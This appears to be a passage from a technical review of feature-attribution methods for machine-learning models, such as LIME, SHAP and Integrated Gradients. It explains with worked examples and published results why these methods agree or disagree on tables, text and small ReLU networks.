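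Unlike LIME with Gaussian perturbations, default LIME also measures a difference on an additive model. Its limit for feature j is then the average of fⱼ over the input's bin minus the average of fⱼ over the other bins.

Interactions can also make Shapley values and Integrated Gradients disagree. For f = x₁x₂² + 0.2x₁ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), adding x₁ raises the output by 0.2 if x₂ is absent and by 1.2 if it is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.7. Adding x₂ raises the output by 0 or 1.0, so its value is 0.5. Integrated Gradients moves both features together along a straight line from the baseline to the input, and gives 0.53 to x₁ and 0.67 to x₂. The two methods use the same baseline and their scores have the same total, 1.2, but they rank the features in opposite orders. The Shapley calculation uses only the values 0 and 1 for each feature, and squaring x₂ doesn't change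 either value. Integrated Gradients uses the gradients along the line, where the square gives x₂ twice as much credit for the product x₁x₂² as x₁.

### Local approximation as a common framework

Han and colleagues place eight attribution methods in one framework. Each method uses a neighbourhood around the input x and finds the linear function g that best matches the model f there. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in the loss, which measures the mismatch between f and g. The loss is either the squared difference between their outputs or, in gradient matching, the squared difference between their gradients.

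| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise around the input, width shrinking to zero | Gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise around the input | Gradient matching |
| Continuous LIME | Gaussian noise around the input | Squared error |
| Gradient times input | Input multiplied by a number just below 1 | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | Input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
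| LIME | Features switched to zero, mostly few at a time | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched to zero, Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | Features switched to zero one at a time | Squared error |

The framework also explains why some methods return slopes and others return contributions. In the first three rows, g takes the perturbed input itself. In the other rows, g takes only the multiplier or the on/off mask, so its coefficients have to include the feature values. Han and colleagues show that giving g the perturbed input instead would turn gradient times input into the plain gradient and remove the multiplication by the input from Integrated Gradients.

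They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as big as that of the best single linear function over the whole input space. This lower bound is zero, and so has no effect, when the model is linear, but no linear explanation can fit a strongly nonlinear model well everywhere. The theorem only concerns errors of fit, though, and two explanations with different errors can still rank the features the same way.

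On a network with three hidden layers, trained on the life-expectancy data, the methods' scores formed the same two clusters as on the linear model. One cluster contained the gradient and SmoothGrad, and the other contained LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. Han and colleagues measured distances between scores and did not compare rankings. Part of the separation therefore reflects scale, since slopes and contributions are different quantities even when they rank the features in the same order.

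### When LIME matches the gradient

The second and third rows of the table have the same neighbourhood and different losses. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that they nevertheless give the same answer. Their continuous LIME draws points a from a Gaussian centred on x with covariance matrix Σ, skips the binning, the distance weights and the penalty, and fits a linear model by least squares. With unlimited samples, the least-squares coefficients are

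Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

where the covariance is taken between each feature and the output. Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian variables, states that this expression equals the average gradient of f over the same Gaussian. That average is exactly what SmoothGrad estimates.

The equality holds for any differentiable f and for ReLU networks. For a ReLU network, continuous LIME converges to an average of the linear regions' exact slopes, weighted by the share of the Gaussian cloud in each region. If nearly all of the cloud lies in the input's own region, LIME must reproduce the exact slopes there. If the cloud covers hundreds of small regions, the average can differ from the slopes at the input even when the fit has no error. Comparing continuous LIME with gradient times input still requires multiplying LIME's coefficients by the feature values.

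Agarwal and colleagues tested the result on small networks with 2, 11 and 15 input features. The distance between the SmoothGrad and continuous LIME explanations fell as they drew more samples and was close to zero at about 100 samples, far fewer than their theoretical bounds require. SmoothGrad converged with fewer samples than continuous LIME, and both needed fewer with a narrower Gaussian.

Busch, Zečević and colleagues (2022) report a similar match in *Attributions Beyond Neural Networks*. They trained networks to reproduce properties of linear programs, which are optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. The plain gradient and a version of LIME that perturbs points around the input gave nearly indistinguishable attributions, while those from Integrated Gradients depended on the baseline. The setting favoured agreement because several of the functions the networks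 had to learn are linear over large areas.

### Different targets and sampling error

Two methods can disagree because they aim at different quantities, or because they estimate the same quantity with too few samples. Let a and b be the scores that the methods would give a feature with unlimited samples, and â and b̂ the scores they actually return. Then

â − b̂ = (a − b) + (â − a) − (b̂ − b)

Drawing more samples shrinks the last two terms but does not change a − b. Rerunning a method with another random seed shows how large its sampling error is. Averaging over many seeds removes most of that error, but it cannot make LIME's slopes match SHAP's contributions.

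Settings such as the kernel width help define the target that LIME estimates. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* reports 100 runs at each of many widths for a model of wine data, and one coefficient changes sign as the kernel widens. The regression penalty also helps define the target. With 5,000 samples, the default ridge penalty makes practically no difference, but a penalty a thousand times larger visibly pulls the coefficients towards zero.

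Sampling error depends partly on the model. An additive model's output is an exact linear function of which features are present, so KernelSHAP finds the exact Shapley values from any set of masks large enough to determine the coefficients. Its error from sampling masks therefore comes entirely from interactions between features. Default LIME is noisy even on a linear model, because feature values vary within each bin and the regression does not account for that variation.

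Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function (the rule for computing the output when features are absent), a baseline, a path and a perturbation distribution. Otherwise, the disagreement reflects the analyst's choices. This is a sound warning against assuming that one method must be wrong whenever two disagree.

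However, it goes too far as a general principle. A gap between methods with different, known targets can reveal a specific property of the model. If Integrated Gradients and gradient times (input minus baseline) give different scores, the slope must change somewhere between the baseline and the input. If exact Shapley values and Integrated Gradients differ under the same single baseline, the model must contain an interaction. When two methods share all four choices, much of the remaining disagreement is likely to be sampling error, which is little evidence about the model.

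### Finding regions where the methods agree

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that remove features from the model and traces their disagreement to interactions and dependence between features. It uses the gaps between the methods' attributions to divide the input space into regions where they agree.

Three effects of a feature differ in how much of its interactions they include. The pure effect is the change in output when the feature is added with all others absent, and the full effect is the change when it is added last. The Shapley value lies between them because it gives the feature a share of each interaction. Herbinger and colleagues prove that, for a given way of removing features, the difference between any two of these effects is a weighted sum of the interactions that involve the feature, so the effects are equal when it has no interactions.

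Default LIME is close to the pure effect. With a wide kernel, its limit for any model is p/(p − 1) times the difference between the model's average output when feature j is in the input's bin and its average output overall. The default kernel is wide enough that, with ten features, each feature outside the input's bin lowers a sample's weight by only about 6%. With enough samples, default LIME and SHAP should therefore differ mainly because of interactions and the rounding to bins.

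SHAP can average over an absent feature's values in the whole dataset (marginal averaging) or only over values that are likely given the features present (conditional averaging). When features are dependent, the two methods can give different Shapley values, even for a linear model.

A toy model shows both effects:

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

X₁ is standard normal, X₂ and X₃ are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and X₄ is normal with mean X₃ and standard deviation 1. The pure effect of X₁ is zero because X₂ is as likely to reverse X₁'s influence as not. The full effect of X₁ is 3x₁x₂, and its marginal Shapley value is half of that. The three agree once the data are split by X₂. Where X₂ = 1, for example, they all equal 3x₁. For X₄, the marginal pure effect is 2x₄. The conditional pure effect adds the expected value of X₃ given x₄, because a high X₄ makes X₃ more likely to be 1. Splitting by X₃ removes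 this extra term.

GRANITE searches for such splits with a decision tree. It tries thresholds on each feature, recomputes two kinds of explanation using only the data on each side, and keeps the split that leaves the smallest total difference between them. It repeats this within each part up to a set depth, then removes splits that barely reduced the difference. To save computation, it usually compares pure and full effects. Reducing the difference between these also brings the Shapley values closer to both.

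Herbinger and colleagues applied this to a neural network, using bicycle-rental data with ten features. One split left 26% of the original disagreement between pure and full effects, and three levels of splits left 3%. For marginal and conditional effects, one split left 37% and three levels left 11%. These percentages measure differences in scores, so we can't tell from them how many rankings changed.

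GRANITE's regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, so an input that combines feature values from two points in a box stays inside it, whereas combining two points in a linear region of a ReLU network can produce an input outside that region. The model can still curve within a box, so removing interactions does not make gradient times input agree with Shapley values. GRANITE does not cover gradient methods.

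The agreement also has drawbacks. Within the region X₂ = 1, X₂ is constant and scores zero, although it determines the direction in which X₁ acts. A reader who looks only at the ranking would miss this influence, which now appears only in the definition of the region. Herbinger and colleagues add that the approach works best when effects change abruptly. A smoothly varying interaction can require so many regions that the explanation becomes hard to read.

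## How closely do LIME and SHAP match the exact attributions of small networks?

On small ReLU networks, LIME and SHAP usually rank features much as the exact attributions do, but the match varies widely between datasets. In the most direct test, Barua and colleagues compared the global rankings of LIME and SHAP with those of Re3, their exact method. Averaged over five datasets, the Spearman correlation with the exact ranking was 0.80 to 0.84 for LIME and 0.85 to 0.92 for SHAP, depending on the network.

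The datasets have between 4 and 57 features. Besides Iris, they are AGMP (31,991 readings from six motion-sensor axes of a mobile phone, labelled standing or walking), Seeds (seven measurements of each of 210 wheat kernels from three varieties), a diabetes dataset (16 features, built from 253,680 American health-survey responses) and Spambase (4,601 e-mails).

On each dataset, Barua and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 8 units, one with hidden layers of 8 and 4 units, and one with hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4 units. They used 80% of the data for training and standardised the continuous inputs. Every network had a test accuracy above 80%. For each feature, they averaged Re3's contributions to the predicted class's probability over the test set to get one global score.

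The table shows the Spearman correlation of each method's global ranking with Re3's.

| Dataset | Features | LIME, 1 layer | LIME, 2 layers | LIME, 3 layers | SHAP, 1 layer | SHAP, 2 layers | SHAP, 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AGMP | 6 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Seeds | 7 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
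| CDC diabetes | 16 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Spambase | 57 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Average | | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

SHAP's lead over LIME comes entirely from Spambase. On the other four datasets, both methods average 0.89 across the three networks. SHAP is closer to the exact ranking on the diabetes data, LIME is closer on Seeds, and on AGMP they tie at two of the three depths.

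Many of the differences in the table amount to very few swaps in the feature rankings. Swapping two adjacent features gives the 0.80 on Iris and the 0.94 on AGMP, and swapping two AGMP features that are two positions apart gives 0.77. SHAP's rise from 0.77 to 0.94 on AGMP and its return to 0.77 could therefore come from a couple of features with nearly equal scores changing places.

Randomly shuffling six features would also produce 0.77 or more about one time in 20. LIME's 0.48 on Spambase is the lowest value in the table, but it is more than three standard deviations above chance. This makes it stronger evidence of some shared ordering than the perfect match on Iris.

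### Agreement on the size of the scores

Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves, and it sometimes gives a different picture.

| Dataset | LIME, 1 layer | LIME, 2 layers | LIME, 3 layers | SHAP, 1 layer | SHAP, 2 layers | SHAP, 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| AGMP | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Seeds | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
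| CDC diabetes | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Spambase | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

On Seeds with three layers, LIME ranks the features in almost the same order as Re3 (Spearman 0.92) but spreads the importance differently over them (Pearson 0.74). On AGMP with three layers, SHAP matches the large scores well (Pearson 0.95) but the order less closely (Spearman 0.77), probably because features with similar scores switch places.

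NDCG, the third measure, is at least 0.92 in all but one comparison, but random rankings also score highly on it. For LIME on Spambase at three layers, NDCG is 0.93 even though the Spearman correlation is 0.48.

Barua and colleagues also ran paired t-tests between each method's top and bottom features, using two of each for Iris and five of each for the other datasets. These tests do not compare the methods with one another. They ranked the features by each method's own scores, so the difference between top and bottom is positive by construction. AGMP has only six features, so four of them are in both the top five and the bottom five.

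### Where the text and the table differ

Barua and colleagues write that Spearman correlation for Iris is 1 at all depths, but their table gives 0.80 for LIME with two layers. The difference hardly matters for the rankings. They report that all three methods put petal width first and petal length second, so the two features that changed places were probably the sepal measurements.

The discrepancy on Seeds matters more for the question of depth. In the text, Spearman correlation is in the mid-0.90s for one and two layers and drops to about 0.75 for three, but no column of the table shows this drop. The table's values for one, two and three layers are 0.92, 0.96 and 0.92 for LIME, and 0.75, 0.82 and 0.75 for SHAP. The text also puts Pearson correlation on Seeds in the low 0.80s, while the table's values range from 0.69 to 0.98.

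The ranges in the text also differ from the table for the other datasets. For Spambase, the text gives Spearman values of 0.47 to 0.62, which fits the LIME column but leaves out SHAP's 0.79 to 0.85. For the diabetes data, the text gives 0.81 to 0.89, but values in the table reach 0.98.

The gaps may exist because the text describes an earlier run of the experiments. If so, they give a rough idea of how much the results change between runs. The table is the better source because it lists every comparison separately, but its second decimal place deserves little weight.

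### What the averaged scores measure

Unlike the exact logit contributions, the probability contributions in this comparison depend on how confident the network is. For two classes, the contribution of feature i to the probability p of the predicted class is

p(1 − p) · aᵢxᵢ

where aᵢ is the slope of the difference between the two logits. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature, so it does not affect the ranking for a single input. It does affect the global average. At p = 0.5 the factor is 0.25, and at p = 0.99 it is about 0.01, so an uncertain prediction gets about 25 times as much weight as a confident one with the same logit contributions.

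SHAP values of the probability, by contrast, can add up to much more than Re3's contributions when the network is confident. Suppose the logit difference is a linear function with no bias term that equals 0 at the baseline and 4.6 at the input. The probability then rises from 0.5 to 0.99, so the SHAP values add up to 0.49. Re3's contributions add up to only 4.6 × 0.0099, or about 0.05, because the softmax is nearly flat at the input. Global SHAP scores therefore give confident predictions much more weight than Re3's do, and the two rankings can differ if the network relies on different features for confident and uncertain predictions.

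The comparison also depends on whether the average uses signed or absolute contributions, which Barua and colleagues do not specify in the main text. For the standardised model f = 5x₁ + x₂, signed contributions to f average to zero. If f is a logit difference and the scores explain whichever class the model predicts, the contributions change sign along with f and no longer cancel. With independent Gaussian features, their signed averages are 3.91 and 0.16, a ratio of 25 to 1, while their absolute averages are 3.99 and 0.80, a ratio of 5 to 1. The order is the same in both cases, but the relative sizes differ, which affects Pearson correlation. In a nonlinear network the order can also change, because signed averaging lowers the score of a feature that often counts against the predicted class.

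The main text also omits the settings for LIME and SHAP, including LIME's kernel width, number of samples and treatment of numerical features, and SHAP's estimator and background data. These settings help define what each method measures. Sarpong and Commey describe the choice of neighbourhood as a modelling assumption about which perturbations should stand in for nearby alternatives. They give the example of MAPLE, a relative of LIME that weights training points using an ensemble of decision trees instead of distance. Changing LIME's neighbourhood could change how strongly its scores correlate with the exact attributions.

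Standardising the inputs probably helped the methods agree. After standardisation, a value of zero is the feature's training mean, so slope times value measures the feature's contribution relative to that mean. SHAP uses nearly the same reference point if its background data come from the training set.

### Limits of the design

All the correlations in the table compare global rankings. For the three-layer network, the main text compares the methods on only one individual prediction, for a flower from the Iris test set. All three methods ranked petal width first and petal length second. The sepal scores differed more. Re3's largely cancelled each other out, LIME's were slightly negative for width and modest for length, and SHAP's were close to zero. Neither this example nor the global averages show how often the methods' rankings agree on individual predictions.

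The experiment cannot isolate the effect of depth. Going from one hidden layer to two adds a layer of 4 units to a first layer of 8. Going from two to three also doubles the first layer to 16 units, and the total rises from 12 hidden units to 28. For Iris, the number of weights and biases rises from 67 to 91 to 267. A change at three layers could come from the extra layer, the wider first layer or the additional weights and biases.

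Feature count is tied to the dataset in the same way. Spambase has the most features, 57 compared with four in Iris, but the two datasets also differ in number of classes, sample size and what their features measure. Spambase's low LIME correlations therefore do not show how feature count alone affects the results.

Barua and colleagues describe a single train-test split and report no repeated training runs in the main text. Networks of the same size can learn different functions from the same data if they start from different random weights. They did rerun the explanation methods with 50 random seeds, but this measures how much LIME and SHAP vary on a fixed network. Without retraining, we can't tell whether the drop in LIME's correlation on Spambase, from 0.61 to 0.48, is typical of three-layer networks or specific to one of them.

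The agreement table also lacks a noise control like the one in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026). Patel kept a classifier fixed, divided one continuous feature, age, into intervals, and measured how much its local scores changed. Patel also reran each method under identical conditions and used the resulting variation as a noise floor. KernelSHAP's change exceeded its floor in all six conditions, but LIME's did so in only two. The feature rankings barely moved, with median Spearman correlations above 0.979. A similar floor for Re3's comparison would show how much of the gap between LIME and the exact ranking comes from LIME's randomness. Global averages should be less noisy than single explanations, but the remaining noise could still matter on Spambase, where LIME varies most between seeds.

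Barua and colleagues also don't report the correlation between LIME and SHAP. Each method's correlation with the exact ranking limits what it could be, but often only loosely. On Spambase at three layers, those correlations are 0.48 for LIME and 0.79 for SHAP, so the correlation between LIME and SHAP could be anywhere from −0.16 to 0.92. The two sampling methods could be much closer to each other than LIME is to Re3, or they could be unrelated.

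### A second comparison with exact scores

Agreement was weaker in the nearest comparable experiment, from *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduced RENTT, which rewrites a ReLU network as an equivalent decision tree. The tree's branches follow the on/off patterns of the hidden units, and each leaf holds the linear formula for one region of the input space. To keep the tree manageable, RENTT builds only the branches that the data reach. It scores importance by multiplying each feature's slope by its value, as Re3 does before the conversion to probabilities.

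Most of the networks had hidden layers of 8 and 4 units, the same as the middle architecture in Re3's test. For global rankings, Monke and colleagues compared the exact scores with Shapley Effects and SAGE, which apply the Shapley formula to the whole model rather than averaging local SHAP values. Shapley Effects measure the model's sensitivity to each feature, and SAGE measures how much predictive power each feature adds.

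Monke and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For Shapley Effects against the exact scores, alpha was 0.83 on Iris, 0.005 on a car-evaluation dataset and −0.41 on a forest-cover dataset. SAGE gave similar results. They conclude that existing methods diverge from the exact scores, and that the divergence grows as the data become more complex.

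Part of this pattern comes from the treatment of signs. The global scores are averages of absolute contributions, with a sign added to show direction. Several of the published alphas can be reproduced only by ranking the signed scores, which puts a feature with a large negative score last. In the car data, safety has an exact score of −3.47, the third largest of six in absolute value but the lowest in signed order, while Shapley Effects rank safety first.

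The next table gives the Spearman correlation between Shapley Effects and the exact scores, calculated from the published values for the networks with 8 and 4 hidden units. One column uses the signed exact scores and the other uses their absolute values.

| Dataset | Features | Signed exact scores | Absolute exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Car evaluation | 6 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
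| California housing | 8 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 8 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Diabetes progression | 10 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Average | | 0.59 | 0.54 |

With absolute sizes, the result is no longer near zero on the car data or near perfect on diabetes diagnosis. The average is still well below the 0.92 that SHAP reached against Re3 in networks with the same hidden layers.

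Differences in design could account for much of that gap. Monke and colleagues scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so slope times value measures a feature's contribution relative to its lowest value, while SHAP measures it relative to the mean. For the linear model f = 4x₁ + x₂ at the input (0.5, 0.9), with both features having a mean of 0.5, slope times value gives 2.0 and 0.9, while SHAP gives 0 and 0.4. The two methods rank the features in opposite order, even though the model is linear and both calculations are correct.

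The same difference appeared in Monke and colleagues' own test of the linear function 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃. LIME and SHAP mostly agreed on the local rankings, but the exact scores showed no clear agreement with either. Monke and colleagues attribute this to the methods' different intercepts (the constant terms to which the feature scores are added), which is another form of the baseline problem.

RENTT's global scores also give every region equal weight, whether it contains one training example or hundreds, whereas Re3 averages over inputs. The Iris network classified only 77% of flowers correctly, so it may have learned a different function from Re3's networks.

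Numerical agreement on local attributions looks much worse, with relative errors between the exact scores and LIME or SHAP of about 1,700% to 10,400% on classification tasks. Most of this gap probably comes from a difference in units, because RENTT reports contributions to the logits, before the final softmax, while LIME and SHAP scores are about the size of changes in probability. The errors are therefore weak evidence about whether the methods rank features similarly.

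In the same study, Monke and colleagues ran a check that casts further doubt on some of the local results. They applied each method to a network and to its equivalent tree, which should give the same scores apart from sampling noise. BreakDown, a method that fixes features at their observed values one after another, gave scores that differed by 0.0005% between the two models on the two-class diabetes data. On Iris, wine and cars, which have three or four classes, the differences exceeded 200%. Since the two models compute the same function, these large differences are more likely to come from a mismatch in the setup, such as explaining different classes, than from a real difference in importance.

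The forest-cover result has a similar weakness. That network was larger, with 64 and 32 hidden units, and the dataset has 54 features. Shapley Effects differed by 321% between the network and its tree, compared with at most 18% on the other datasets. The negative alpha is therefore poor evidence that agreement fails in larger networks.

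## How much do the methods agree in wider comparisons on tables, text and images?

The comparisons with exact attributions cover only small ReLU networks. Decision trees have no useful gradients, and LSTMs and Transformers, two common kinds of text model, are not piecewise linear. For such models, researchers usually compare attribution methods with one another, which measures agreement but does not show which method is right. On tables, methods that measure the same quantity from the same baseline often rank features similarly. Most other pairs agree less, and on one Transformer text model they barely agree.

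### Tables

Krishna and colleagues coined the term "disagreement problem". They compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which makes 15 pairs. Two of their four datasets are tables: COMPAS, with seven features for each of 4,937 defendants, and German Credit, with 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. On each table they trained a logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a ReLU network with four hidden layers.

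For the COMPAS network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Sampling error is unlikely to be the cause, because KernelSHAP used all 128 subsets of the seven features, which gives exact Shapley values, and the researchers chose sample sizes for the other methods at which the explanations had stopped changing. However, the count includes a pair even if its average correlation was positive. With only seven features, swapping the first and last in a ranking lowers a perfect correlation to −0.29.

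For every measure and model, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. The first two methods measure slopes and the last two measure contributions. Every pair that crossed these two groups disagreed strongly.

On both tables, the methods disagreed about as much for the neural network as for logistic regression, or more. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods make different errors. That may explain some of the difference between the models, but it can't explain the split between the two groups, which also appears in logistic regression. There, each partial derivative is the feature's weight times a positive number shared by all features, so the rankings split as they do for a linear model.

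The methods disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS. Rank agreement was lower for both the network and the logistic regression, although the agreement expected by chance also falls, from 0.14 with COMPAS's seven features to 0.05 with German Credit's 20. For the two tree models, only LIME and KernelSHAP could be compared, and they disagreed to a similar degree on both.

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of COMPAS explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners. For each pair, according to the paper's appendix, they picked the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best. Even so, 68% of the answers were "mostly disagree" or "completely disagree". Everyone who compared the plain gradient with SmoothGrad found some agreement, and everyone who compared it with Integrated Gradients found some disagreement.

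More recently, Pratama and Tseng explained a credit-default model that combines four boosted-tree models and one neural network. SHAP's and LIME's global top tens had an overlap of 0.8, but the Kendall correlation for the shared features was only 0.43. The two top threes had just one feature in common. When they applied SHAP to each of the five component models separately, the average top-ten overlap was 0.86 and the average Kendall correlation was 0.78. Switching from SHAP to LIME therefore changed the ranking more than switching from one component model to another. Part of the gap between SHAP and LIME may arise because the SHAP averages cover 100 applications and the LIME averages only 50.

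### Why neural-network methods form groups

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) sort the methods designed for neural networks into four groups. One of these methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), distributes the network's output backwards through the layers. Another, DeepLIFT, also works backwards, but distributes the difference between each unit's activation for the input and for a baseline.

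| Group | Examples | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Gradient, SmoothGrad | Slope near the input |
| Fixed reference | Gradient times input, LRP | Contribution relative to a built-in reference, usually zero |
| Chosen reference | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Contribution relative to one chosen baseline |
| Shapley-based | Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP | Contribution relative to an average over many baselines |

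Grad-SHAP averages the results of Integrated Gradients over many baselines, and Deep-SHAP does the same with DeepLIFT. Some methods in different groups give the same scores under certain conditions. In a ReLU network, the basic form of LRP matches gradient times input. If the network also has no biases, one version of DeepLIFT with a zero baseline does too.

Koenen and Wright trained their own network on COMPAS and again found that the methods ranked features differently for individual defendants. When they instead compared the methods' scores for one feature at a time across defendants, the scores correlated highly for all methods except those based on plain gradients.

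Both results can hold because changing the baseline shifts a feature's scores. An example is f = x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 2.5), where x₁ has mean 0 and x₂ has mean 2. With a zero baseline, the contributions are 1 and 2.5, so x₂ ranks first. With the means as the baseline, they are 1 and 0.5, so x₁ ranks first. The two scores for x₂ differ by 2 at every input, so they are perfectly correlated across inputs.

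Koenen and Wright simulated data in which they knew each feature's true effect. They trained 200 networks per setting and correlated each method's scores for a feature with its true effects. When they standardised numerical features and gave each category its own 0-or-1 column, most methods outside the prediction-sensitive group tracked the true effects well. Gradient times input did worse on nonlinear effects. Without standardisation, methods with a zero baseline also did worse, but Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT recovered when they used feature means as the baseline.

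Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of the disagreement. Their simulations support this, but they covered only uncorrelated features and additive functions, which have no interactions. Interactions can make Shapley values and Integrated Gradients rank features differently even with the same baseline, as the example f = x₁x₂² + 0.2x₁ showed.

In another simulation, only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and Koenen and Wright counted how many of those 10 had one of the ten largest absolute scores for each input. The plain gradient had failed to track the size of the effects, but it separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly when the effects were linear. When an influential feature's value is close to the baseline, its contribution is close to zero even though its slope is not, so a ranking by contribution can put it near the bottom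 for that input.

The groups also appear in models that detect attacks on computer networks. In *Agree to Disagree*, Dietz, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024) trained two neural networks and three tree-based models on three datasets, with ten features each. For the deeper neural network on one dataset, they list the five features with the largest total scores under each method. SHAP and LIME share four of the five, and Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT share all five. SHAP and Integrated Gradients share three. LIME and Integrated Gradients share two, close to the 2.5 expected by chance.

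These groups were much less distinct on a second dataset, where explanations of similar models tended to agree. Many of that dataset's features describe packet sizes. One method might rank the mean size first and another the maximum, so the explanations were closer in meaning than their rankings were. For 1,000 individual inputs per dataset, Dietz and colleagues also counted how many features matched, from the top of the rankings down, before the first mismatch. Chance would give an average of 0.11 matches, and many pairs of explanations fell below that. Some of those pairs were explanations of different models, so this result does not isolate disagreement between methods.

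### Text

For text, Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read, to sort news articles into four topics. They compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, a quarter of the average text length of about 44 words. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. This is a strict measure, and chance would give about 2%. Agreement was better across complete rankings, where LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were about 0.4 to 0.6 and KernelSHAP's were 0.2 to 0.4.

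A year earlier, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP in *Order in the Court*. They used two kinds of text model: a BiLSTM, which reads each text in both directions, and DistilBERT, a compact Transformer that processes all words together and computes how much each should draw on the others. They explained predictions for 500 examples from each of five datasets. The task for IMDb and SST-2 is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For MNLI and SNLI it is to decide whether one sentence implies another, and for Quora whether two questions are duplicates.

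The average Kendall correlation between methods was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. These averages exclude two pairs, Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, and DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, because the methods in each pair share most of their calculation. A correlation of 0.43 means that two methods put about 71% of word pairs in the same order, and 0.11 means about 55%, compared with 50% by chance. DistilBERT was the more accurate model on all five datasets, so poor performance does not explain why the methods agreed less on it.

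The table gives the Kendall correlations for three pairs of methods. IG stands for Integrated Gradients.

| Dataset | LIME and Grad-SHAP, BiLSTM | LIME and Grad-SHAP, DistilBERT | Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, BiLSTM | Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, DistilBERT | IG and Grad-SHAP, BiLSTM | IG and Grad-SHAP, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| SST-2 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
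| MNLI | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Quora | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| SNLI | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.39 |

On the BiLSTM, agreement was much higher for single reviews than for pairs of texts. DistilBERT shows no such pattern.

Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but they can produce nearly unrelated rankings. On DistilBERT, their correlation never exceeds 0.18. A result for "SHAP" on a Transformer may therefore hold for only one of its estimators.

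The last two columns give a rough idea of how much sampling error contributes. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP both used a meaningless padding token as the baseline, so they measure nearly the same quantity, but Grad-SHAP estimates it from random points between the baseline and the input. Their correlation on DistilBERT is only 0.39 to 0.55, probably mostly because of estimation error, which would also lower Grad-SHAP's agreement with the other methods.

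Near-ties are unlikely to be the main cause of the low correlations. *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, the same group's follow-up paper, reports similar results with Pearson correlation, which uses the scores rather than the ranks.

More recent work on Transformers and other large sequence models also finds limited agreement. *Position* (2026) compares five methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, on three networks pre-trained on DNA sequences. The features are positions in the sequence. Rank correlations and overlap among the top 20 positions were low, and no single network or DNA-binding protein accounted for the low agreement.

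*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses attributions to rank candidate explanations that a language model gives for its own answers. Across 10,880 commonsense questions, LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients chose the same top explanation about 20% of the time, and overlap among the top three was about 0.6. These figures describe rankings of whole explanations, so they are not directly comparable with agreement on words. The paper also reports fine-tuning models to make their explanations more consistent with their answers, as measured by one attribution method. The improvement largely disappeared when measured with another.

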